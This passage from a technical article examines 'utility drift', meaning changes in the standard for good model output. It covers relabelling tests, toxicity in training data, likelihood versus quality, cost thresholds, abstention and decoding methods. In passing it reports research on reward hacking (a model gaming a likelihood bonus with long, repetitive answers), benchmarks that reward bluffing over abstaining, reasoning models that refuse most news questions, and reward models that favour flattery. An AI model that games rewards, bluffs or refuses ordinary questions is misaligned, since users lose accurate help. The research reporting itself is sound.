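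The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark around the stricter standard. More than 20 maintainers created the tasks and defined what they would merge (Lu, Pan et al., *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score for quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 53.3%. SWE-2 fell much further, from 50.0% to 23.9%, and went from ahead of Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 to behind all three.

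The new version has stricter requirements for correctness and design, so some of the fall in scores may reflect a higher standard. But the tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. METR avoided this problem by having both standards applied to the same code.

### Detecting a change with 200 relabelled items

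An operator who suspects that the standard for good output has changed needs new labels on stored outputs, because other checks miss the change. Recent inputs may be identical to older ones, and a frozen model tested against its old labels gets the same score however much the standard has changed. Pinterest repeats a test against fixed labels because any change in the score must then come from a technical fault.

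Suppose a company has kept 200 questions and the answers its assistant gave to them in January. Reviewers labelled 150 of the answers acceptable and 50 unacceptable at the time. The company then changes its policy, and in June it has two groups of reviewers from the same pool label all 200 answers again, one using the January policy and the other using the June policy.

| Policy used in June | Acceptable to unacceptable | Unacceptable to acceptable | Total changed |
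|---|---|---|---|
| January policy | 8 | 6 | 14 (7%) |
| June policy | 28 | 6 | 34 (17%) |

The first row shows how often labels change when the policy stays the same. The difference between the rows, 10 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the new policy, with a margin of error of about six points. Under the June policy, 128 of the 200 answers (64%) are acceptable, compared with 75% in January, so the assistant looks worse even though its answers and the questions have not changed.

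The direction of the changes provides a second check. If the standard has stayed the same, the two rounds of labels are interchangeable, so changes should be equally common in both directions. A split of 8 to 6 is consistent with that, but a split at least as uneven as 28 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 times. This check would miss a policy change that newly permits as many answers as it newly forbids, so the company still needs the first row.

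Without a written policy, reviewers have no old standard to go back to. The company can instead ask the same people to label the items twice within a few days and estimate noise from the number of changed labels. Reviewers should not rely on their memory of the first round when they label the items again. In the kidney study, the researchers reduced this problem by shuffling the order of the patients and their features each time.

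The 17% in the table applies to the 200 items, which may not be typical. Pinterest deliberately fills its golden set with rare and borderline posts. Suppose the company did the same, so that 100 of its 200 answers are borderline, although such answers make up only 5% of normal use. If 30 of the 34 changes are among the borderline answers and 4 among the others, the share of everyday answers whose label changes is

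0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.3%.

A random sample can miss a narrow change. If a new rule affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. A company that knows which topic the rule concerns should take extra samples from that topic.

Disagreement between reviewers can also look like a change in standards. Suppose the share of users who consider an answer acceptable stays at 60%. A panel of five random users will have a majority in favour 68% of the time, so two such panels will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Keeping the same reviewers in both rounds of review helps, as does recording the share in favour instead of the majority verdict.

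Pinterest measures disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two reviewers each label 75% of answers acceptable, they will agree on 62.5% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.6. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the reviewers' training has not worked. When reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding. If the policy was recently rewritten, an obvious possibility is that they are still applying the old one.

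People can agree on the wording of a rule and still interpret it differently. All nine participants in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" in the output without the hashtag symbol. If the second person took over labeling from the first, the labels would change even though neither person had changed their mind.

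### Old preferences and changing norms

Developers who train on human preferences may combine judgments collected over several years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) points out that standard training methods treat old and new judgments alike, so a real change in preferences looks like random error. Suppose 80 older comparisons favour a cautious answer and 20 recent ones favour a direct answer. Without dates, it appears that 80% of people want caution, even if nobody does any more.

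Their method multiplies the weight of each comparison by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step back in time. If γ is 0.9 and the older comparisons are 20 steps behind the recent ones, each older comparison has a weight of about 0.12. The 80 older comparisons then count as about 10, and the share in favour of caution drops to a third. In the researchers' experiments, this worked better than standard training when preferences had changed and about as well when they had not. However, they simulated the changes, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data. The method also assumes recent preferences deserve more weight, which is doubtful if people were tired or following a passing fashion.

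Models may also influence the standards by which people judge them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue that personal assistants could slow changes in norms by anchoring people to their past values. In their mathematical model, conditions in society determine which values would serve people best. At each step, a person moves a fraction w of the way toward those values and a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's record of what the person used to value. The assistant updates this record by a fraction λ. If the best values move at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by a distance of

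(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the distance is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the distance drops to 0.048. If the assistant never updates, the equations imply that the person falls further behind as long as the best values keep moving.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that assistants pull people toward their own past. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which opinionated writing assistants shifted users' views, but those users moved toward the assistant's opinion, which may have been new to them. In the model, conditions in society also determine which values are good, so every delay counts as a loss. The researchers acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary, and a delay could do good if the new norm turned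 out to be a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their standards to a model: the EvalGen participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns after seeing what the model produced. If regular users of an assistant do this more widely, a company that recruits reviewers only from them might detect less drift than it would with people who seldom use the assistant.

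## Why a model keeps serving the old objective

A company that changes its standard but leaves its model frozen will go on getting much the same outputs as before. The reasons form a short argument:

Premise 1: Training leads a model to give high likelihood to text that was good under the old objective.

Premise 2: Some of that text is bad under the new objective.

Premise 3: Decoding favours outputs with high likelihood.

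Conclusion: The outputs that decoding favours need not be good under the new objective.

Josifoski and colleagues make a similar argument, without breaking it into steps. The conclusion is fairly weak, since it allows for bad outputs without predicting how many. The number depends on how much of the training text is bad under the new objective, and on whether the inputs lead the model toward that text. For example, a new rule against insults would change almost nothing for a model trained only on polite letters.

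The number of bad outputs also depends on the decoding method. Suppose a model gives the toxic continuations of some prompt a total probability of 4%. Plain sampling will produce one of them about once in 25 attempts, while greedy search will produce one either every time or never.

### Toxic text in GPT-2's training data

The classic evidence for premises 1 and 2 is *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 2020. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They used the first half of each of the 100,000 sentences, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. For each prompt, each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using top-p sampling with p = 0.9.

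GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, had similar rates of 87% and 50%.

These figures are high partly because every prompt had 25 chances to go wrong. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.026)^25 ≈ 0.48.

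Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated a single continuation per prompt with GPT-2. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. At equal risk, a rate of 4.2% would produce at least one toxic continuation for 66% of prompts, not 48%, so some prompts are probably much riskier than others. (The comparison is rough, because Perspective API changed between the two studies.)

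Gehman and colleagues also scored GPT-2's training text for toxicity. Of about 8 million documents, 4.3% (roughly 340,000) were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude offensive forums. At least 40,000 documents had been linked on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted. An open copy of the dataset, which other researchers had assembled in a similar way, was 2.1% toxic.

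An experiment suggests that toxic text in the training data is related to toxic text in the output. When researchers trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents alone, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced toxic text at least once rose from 48% to 77%. Another result shows how hard it is to stop a model from using part of what it has learned. CTRL is a model that imitates different kinds of source depending on a control code. With its code for web links, it produced toxic text at least once for 50% of non-toxic prompts. The code for Wikipedia lowered this only to 44%, probably because the same weights had also learned from the web.

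### Newer models on toxicity tests

Post-training has reduced the problem considerably. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of two open models on prompts from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that draws on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
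| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The paper wrongly describes these percentages as average toxicity scores. The base Llama model's expected maximum score on toxic prompts is 0.84, so its average cannot be higher than that. The percentages are more likely to be the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in the 2020 study. Even so, they are not comparable with GPT-2's because the prompt selection and the classifier differ.

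The post-trained models do well on ordinary prompts but much worse on toxic ones. Even prompts without slurs can elicit toxic responses. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested post-trained Llama and Qwen models on ToxiGen, a dataset of prejudiced statements about minority groups, written in outwardly polite language. Between 34% and 40% of the responses were toxic. This stress test does not measure how often the models produce toxic text in normal use.

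Later training can undo some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares assistants with the reasoning models that developers made from them, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On toxic prompts, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the original assistants, 20.3% for models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, 31.4% for models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, and 41.9% for models trained on examples of written-out reasoning. All three kinds of training aimed to improve reasoning, and none explicitly rewarded the models for staying polite.

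The worst group also refused about three quarters of the questions on 2023 news, so the damage went well beyond toxicity. For premise 1, this shows that a late stage of training can weaken what an earlier stage taught.

All these models are small compared with the leading commercial assistants, which may well do better. Kini and colleagues found that the developers' documents for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cover safety and stereotyping but not toxicity.

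### Likelihood and utility of the same outputs

Toxicity tests show that models produce bad text, but not how its likelihood compares with that of good text. To measure this directly, Josifoski and colleagues ran three decoding methods on each task: greedy search, beam search and stochastic beams, a variant of beam search that adds random noise. They recorded each output's likelihood and utility, then calculated the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

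For non-toxic text, the correlation between an output's likelihood under GPT-2 and its utility was −0.10, 0.03 or 0.10, depending on the method. Likelihood was therefore almost useless for predicting which of two outputs was less toxic. In information extraction, where the definition of a good output had not changed, likelihood predicted quality well.

These correlations compare outputs for different inputs. A decoding method has to choose between outputs for the same input, so the researchers also looked at the five candidates that beam search was considering when it finished. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

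τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Five candidates make ten pairs. If likelihood and utility order eight pairs the same way and two the opposite way, τ is 0.6.

For proteins, τ was negative at every level of likelihood. The task was to design proteins that do not dissolve, but the more likely candidates tended to be more soluble. For non-toxic text, τ was positive among the most likely outputs, which seems to contradict the near-zero correlations. The researchers' explanation is that the model assigns most of its likelihood to "low-utility regions" of the output space, so likelihood may rank the candidates correctly when none of them is good.

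Suppose the candidates for one prompt include three insults with likelihoods of 0.020, 0.012 and 0.007 and non-toxicity scores of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. Both measures rank the insults in the same order, so τ is 1, and beam search returns the most likely insult, which is also the mildest. A polite continuation would score 0.95, but its likelihood is 0.0004, so it never becomes a candidate.

This can be true even though about 96% of GPT-2's sampled continuations of non-toxic prompts were harmless, if the harmless continuations are numerous and individually unlikely while a toxic one is a stock phrase. Gehman and colleagues noticed that many of the innocuous prompts that led every unmodified model to write highly toxic text ended partway through a common expression, such as "full of". One crude word may be the most likely ending for such a phrase even if the polite endings are more probable in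 total.

### Why a weak correlation does not show drift

If the argument is right, likelihood will be a poor guide to utility after drift. But a poor guide does not by itself show that drift has occurred. In translation, the correlation was −0.56 for beam search and −0.52 for greedy search, much worse than for toxicity, although the researchers did not expect any utility drift.

Josifoski and colleagues call the translation result an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a substitute measure stops tracking the real goal once someone optimises it heavily, even though the goal stays the same. Utility drift is a different problem because the goal itself changes, so even gentle optimisation can lead in the wrong direction.

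A later experiment shows Goodhart's law more clearly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a model rewarded for following instructions, with a bonus for responses to which the original model assigned a high probability. Training raised the typical probability of a token from 0.22 to 0.51 (an average log-likelihood of −1.50 to −0.68), but the quality score, measured by the same standard throughout, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses became more than three times as long and very repetitive, since a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

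The translation figures may also owe something to the way the researchers measured likelihood. Their plot shows each output's log-likelihood relative to that of the human reference translation. If the correlations use the same measure, they could be negative even for a good translation system. Consider two invented sentences:

| | Log-likelihood of reference | Log-likelihood of output | Difference | BLEU |
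|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator stayed close to the original | −12 | −11 | +1 | High |
| Translator took liberties | −40 | −15 | +25 | Low |

In the second row, the system's literal translation may be accurate, but it shares few words with the reference, so it scores badly. The row with the larger difference has the lower BLEU score, so the correlation is negative. If we used the outputs' own log-likelihoods, −11 and −15, the correlation would be positive. Yoshida reports that another comparison, by Wiher and colleagues in 2022, found a positive relationship between probability and quality in translation.

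Faulty training data can have a similar effect, as the black frames did in Yoshida's television example. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings often used to train translation systems, includes German texts paired with empty English translations. Yoshida found that these make up 0.39% of the German–English pairs, or about 1 in 256. If a translator could choose between two equally likely wordings at eight points in a text, there are 256 good translations, and an empty one can be about as likely as any of them.

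Another weakness of the comparison between tasks is that only information extraction and translation are free of drift, and each task has its own model. GPT-2 differs from the information extraction model in its training data and in what its developers trained it to do, as well as in whether the objective changed.

The tasks also differ in how many good answers they allow. Information extraction recovers a definite set of facts from a sentence, while a toxicity prompt can be continued in countless acceptable ways. The earlier studies Yoshida reviews generally found that searching for the most likely output works worse on more open tasks. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but 100 flips will give between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time. The most likely text on an open task may be similarly unlike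 typical good text. This could explain much of the difference between information extraction and toxicity even if nobody had changed the objective.

A better test would score the same outputs from the same model twice. For GPT-2, people could rate how plausible each continuation is as web text and, separately, how acceptable it is in a chat with customers. If the likelihood GPT-2 assigns to a continuation tracked the first rating but not the second, only the change of objective could explain the difference.

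### When the old objective is a learned preference

Apart from the very large MT-NLG, the models in these experiments were small, and none had gone through the kind of post-training that assistants receive. For an assistant, premise 1 has to be revised to say that training makes the model assign high likelihood to responses that a reward model scored highly, among those that already had some probability under the base model.

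The mathematics of preference training makes this more exact. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the ideal result of maximising reward minus the penalty β × KL as a "tilt" of the original probabilities:

new probability = original probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this.

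The question about a medicine's dose shows what happens when the rules change after training. The rewards below are the old utilities from that example, the original probabilities are invented, and β is 0.2.

| Answer | Old utility (reward) | Original probability | Probability after training | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an exact dose | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Gives the usual range and suggests a pharmacist | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
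| Names no dose and refers the user to a doctor | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.9 |

Training raises the average utility of a sampled answer from 0.74 to 0.85 under the old rules, but lowers it from 0.47 to 0.24 under the new ones. The more effectively developers trained the model to give the answers the old rules favored, the more they have to correct when the new rules penalize those answers. This does not always happen. For toxicity, the preferences developers train on mostly agree with the standards customers apply, which is why post-trained models do better than base models on toxicity tests.

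The formula multiplies the original probabilities rather than replacing them, so some of the web-text objective survives. Some of it also enters through human preferences. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who compare responses tend to favour the one to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would therefore still reward conventional phrasing, and collecting more comparisons would not correct this. A company that later wants an unusual style would have to counteract both the original probabilities and the rewards.

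Reward models also get people's preferences wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on pairs of responses that differed in a single feature, and found that the models often relied on such features more than people did. Some apparent drift may therefore be an error that has been there since training. Customers who complain about flattering answers may have changed their minds, or may never have liked flattery as much as the reward model's scores implied.

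### Probability and correctness in newer models

More recent experiments let us compare base and post-trained models on the same tasks. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested Qwen and Olmo models with up to about 8 billion weights on mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction following. For each model and task, they checked whether likelier answers were more often correct.

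Across questions within the same task, post-trained models mostly showed a positive relationship, which was strongest in mathematics. IFEval tests instruction following by asking for responses that meet requirements a program can check, such as a particular format. On this benchmark, the relationship was negative in base models, often strongly so, but slightly positive in post-trained models.

This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective than comparing toxicity with information extraction does. The questions and the standard are the same, and the models come from the same families, but only the post-trained versions have been trained to follow instructions. A base model may well give high likelihood to a natural continuation that ignores the requested format. However, Zenn and Geiping also found that likelihood generally becomes a better guide as a model's accuracy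 rises. Post-training may therefore have changed the sign of the relationship by making the models more capable, and greater ability is hard to separate from a different objective in instruction following.

The results were less encouraging when the researchers compared 32 responses to the same prompt to see whether the likelier ones were more often correct. In both base and post-trained models, the correlations between likelihood and correctness centred on zero, and mathematics was the only task where they were positive on average. When the researchers chose an answer by majority vote among the 32 responses, giving likelier responses more weight usually produced worse results than counting every vote equally.

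Changing the decoding settings did not solve the problem either. New settings nearly always changed the likelihood of the outputs, but when likelihood rose, accuracy fell about as often as it improved. This happened even though the definition of a good output had not changed in these tests, so an operator who responds to a new standard by lowering the temperature or adding beams is unlikely to gain much.

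In preference-trained models, there is even a reason to expect better responses to be less likely under the original model. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log(new probability) = log(original probability) + reward/β − log Z.

If two responses are equally likely after training, the one with the higher reward must have been less likely before training. With β at 0.2, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher was 2.7 times less likely. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) proves that this kind of trade-off holds for large collections of sampled text, and suggests that a higher temperature can sometimes raise the average reward. This is still the old reward, so raising it improves an assistant only by the standard it was trained on.

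After preference training, a bad output can also still be the most likely one. Yoshida considers a request for a sonnet. If there are 2^100 acceptable sonnets and the model gives them equal probability, each is so unlikely that "I can't" could easily be more probable than any of them. Real assistants vary much less. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 responses began with "Upon". With so few poems sharing the probability, a search for the most likely response might return a poem instead of a refusal.

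Likelihood still helps to remove very poor answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) examined answers to mathematics and common-sense questions and found that raising the minimum acceptable likelihood improved the detection of bad answers quickly at first, then hardly at all. The paper recommends setting a minimum likelihood rather than maximising it. If new rules on medical advice prohibited exact doses, such a minimum would still catch a garbled answer, but a fluent answer that stated an exact dose would pass.

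## When only the costs of errors change

A new standard is easiest to meet when it changes how much each kind of error matters but not the facts the model predicts. The forum that became stricter after a scandal, for example, can keep its classifier's estimates and replace only the rule that turns them into decisions.

### Moving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a comment is toxic. Let FN (for "false negative") be the cost of publishing a toxic comment, and FP ("false positive") the cost of blocking a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Publishing then has an expected cost of p × FN, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × FP. Blocking is at least as good as publishing when

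(1 − p) × FP ≤ p × FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ FP / (FP + FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold in a more general form that also allows correct decisions to have costs. If both errors are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed toxic comment becomes nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose the forum receives 1,000 comments and its estimates are accurate:

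| Estimated p | Comments | Toxic | Harmless | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 | 784 | Publish | Publish |
| 0.20 | 150 | 30 | 120 | Publish | Block |
| 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 15 | Block | Block |

The old threshold produces 46 misses and 15 false alarms, which cost 46 × 9 + 15 = 429 under the new standard. The new threshold produces 16 misses and 135 false alarms, which cost 279. Errors more than double, from 61 to 151, so a forum that tracked only accuracy would conclude that its filter had become worse.

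Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves decisions unchanged, so in the simple case above the forum only has to settle the ratio between the two costs. That ratio can differ from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount of the payment, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A forum could similarly set a lower threshold for comments on its front page.

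Developers could instead retrain the classifier on rebalanced data, keeping all the toxic examples but only a ninth of the harmless ones, and leave the threshold at 0.5. Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from the probabilities. Those methods do not include neural networks, but moving a threshold is also practical because the forum can do it in a minute and undo it just as quickly.

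The probabilities have to be accurate near the new threshold. When the threshold was 0.5, it didn't matter whether comments with a score of 0.05 were toxic 5% or 15% of the time, because the forum published them either way. With a threshold of 0.1, the forum should block them if 15% are toxic. The forum could check the probabilities by labelling 200 comments that score about 0.1. If the probabilities are accurate, about 10% of these comments should be toxic, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

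If the scores are wrong as probabilities but still rank comments correctly, the forum can try different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng (2008) describe this method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

### Answering or abstaining

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that can either answer a question or say that it does not know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

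p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one that is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

If t is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks score models this way, which rewards developers for building models that bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When a company uses such a model for work in which wrong answers do harm, errors are worse than they were on the benchmarks, even though the correct answers are the same.

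The paper proposes stating the threshold in the question, such as by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because mistakes lose 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do better if it is high and a bold one if it is low, but a single model can be best in both cases if the prompt states the penalty. The threshold also becomes part of the input x, so a later change in the penalty no longer counts as utility drift. This only helps the company if the model acts on the threshold in the prompt.

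### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions under several thresholds. Stating the rule in the prompt improved scores. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

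All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model had a negative average score, so it would have scored higher by never answering. Results improved when the model answered twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Small open models responded much less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights at different stages of post-training, for a total of 12 versions. When the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention should have risen, but it fell by 5.5 percentage points. On 40% of the questions, one version abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.

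Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate at a threshold of 0.75 from 20% to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The 91% alone could therefore mislead an operator into thinking that the models were following the rule.

A model that estimated that nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being correct would be right to abstain at every threshold. Moon therefore also gave the models the probability directly. If the prompt stated that an answer had a 70% chance of being correct, for instance, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46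 and 0.31, but their abstention rates still barely changed with the threshold when they had to judge their own answers.

An operator can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the response into a probability, and released only answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method scored clearly better than adding the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

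Those results depended on labels from the same dataset as the questions. When the labels came from one trivia dataset and the questions from another, the method released too many answers at 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. With the two datasets swapped, it released too few answers but still did well. The number of labels also mattered. For one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining at 0.75, but 200 were enough.

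Further training was not a reliable substitute. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, so the failure may be specific to the model or the training data.

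### Calibration after post-training

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Pretraining encourages calibration. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to answers that are correct only 60% of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss on whether they are correct is 0.78, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67, so gradient descent pushes the model toward 0.6. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

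The formula for preference training in the previous section suggests why. Suppose that, on some type of question, a base model gives one option a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and that these figures are accurate. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average rewards of the two options are also 0.6 and 0.4. With β at 0.2, ideal training raises the probability of the first option to

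0.6 × e^(0.6/0.2) / (0.6 × e^(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × e^(0.4/0.2)) = 0.80.

The option is still correct only 60% of the time, but software that answers whenever the probability exceeds 0.75 would now give it.

In the four model families Moon studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (average confidence minus accuracy) grew by about nine percentage points between instruction tuning and preference training, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon adjusted each version's temperature to fit labelled answers, the two stages were about equally well calibrated, so most of the damage was repairable. Preference training had made the probabilities more extreme without much affecting how well they separated correct answers from wrong ones.

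Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because the likelihood of a text is not the probability that it is correct. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer but split its probability between them. An operator can instead ask the model whether an answer is correct, as Moon did, or sample several answers and count how many agree.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

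Comparing samples also makes it possible to choose among many outputs, instead of only between publishing and blocking or answering and abstaining. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, as *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) sets it out, the software samples a number of outputs, compares every pair, and returns the output with the highest average utility against the rest. The score of an output h is

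score(h) = average of u(h, r) over the other samples r,

where u(h, r) is how good h would be if r were the ideal output.

For example, a shop's assistant has to tell a customer how long a delivery will take. Five samples from the model say 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6 days. The table shows the average cost of each estimate against the other four samples under three different standards. (Cost is negative utility, so lower is better.)

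| Estimate | Any error costs 1 | Each day of error costs 1 | Each day late costs 3, each day early costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.75 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 days | 1.00 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| 5 days | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 days | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The best estimate is 2 days under the first standard, 3 under the second and 5 under the third. If the shop decides that late parcels annoy customers more than early ones please them, it can change the utility function and keep the same model.

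For translation and other text, u is usually a measure of similarity. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) lists several that operators can substitute for one another, including BERTScore and COMET. The chosen output has to resemble the other samples, and an empty translation resembles almost none of them, so this method is less likely than a search for the most probable text to return one. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. A hundred samples require about 10,000 comparisons, and with a neural measure such as COMET, each one requires running a large network.

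### When the old predictions no longer help

These methods only work if the new utility depends on something the model already predicts. If the forum decides that cruel sarcasm counts as toxic, its classifier still estimates toxicity under the old definition. A sarcastic comment might score 0.03, the same as hundreds of harmless ones, and any threshold low enough to block it would block them too. Similarly, an assistant with perfectly calibrated estimates may give its answer about a dose a 95% chance of being correct, but the new rules on medical advice forbid the answer anyway.

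Minimum Bayes risk decoding also requires samples that are acceptable as references. Ideally, the software would compare each candidate with outputs that people consider good, but it uses the model's own samples instead. According to *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024), this assumes that the model reliably approximates what people would write. GPT-2 may approximate web text quite well, but web text is the wrong reference for a company that wants to avoid insults.

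Suppose GPT-2 produces ten continuations of a prompt. Three are the same crude phrase, and seven are polite but all different. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The crude phrase has an average similarity to the other nine samples of (2 × 1 + 7 × 0.1)/9 = 0.30, while each polite continuation averages 0.10. The software returns the crude phrase because it has the highest average, even though 70% of the samples are polite. Drawing more samples would not help if the proportions stayed the same. The software would choose well if the polite continuations were the ones that resembled each other, but nothing ensures that.

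The company could replace similarity with a score for non-toxicity, but that score depends only on the candidate h, not the reference r. Every comparison for a given candidate would then produce the same number, so averaging would have no effect. The software would choose the sample that a separate toxicity classifier rates best.

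## Choosing outputs with a scorer for the new objective

A company with a scorer for its new standard can leave the model frozen and use the scorer to choose among the model's outputs. This works only if the model produces good outputs often enough and the scorer accurately scores the outputs it ranks highest, which may be unusual.

### The reweighted distribution

In the ideal case, preference training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β). A company can aim for the same kind of change during decoding, with the new utility u in place of the old reward:

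q(y|x) = p(y|x) × e^(u(y|x)/β) / Z.

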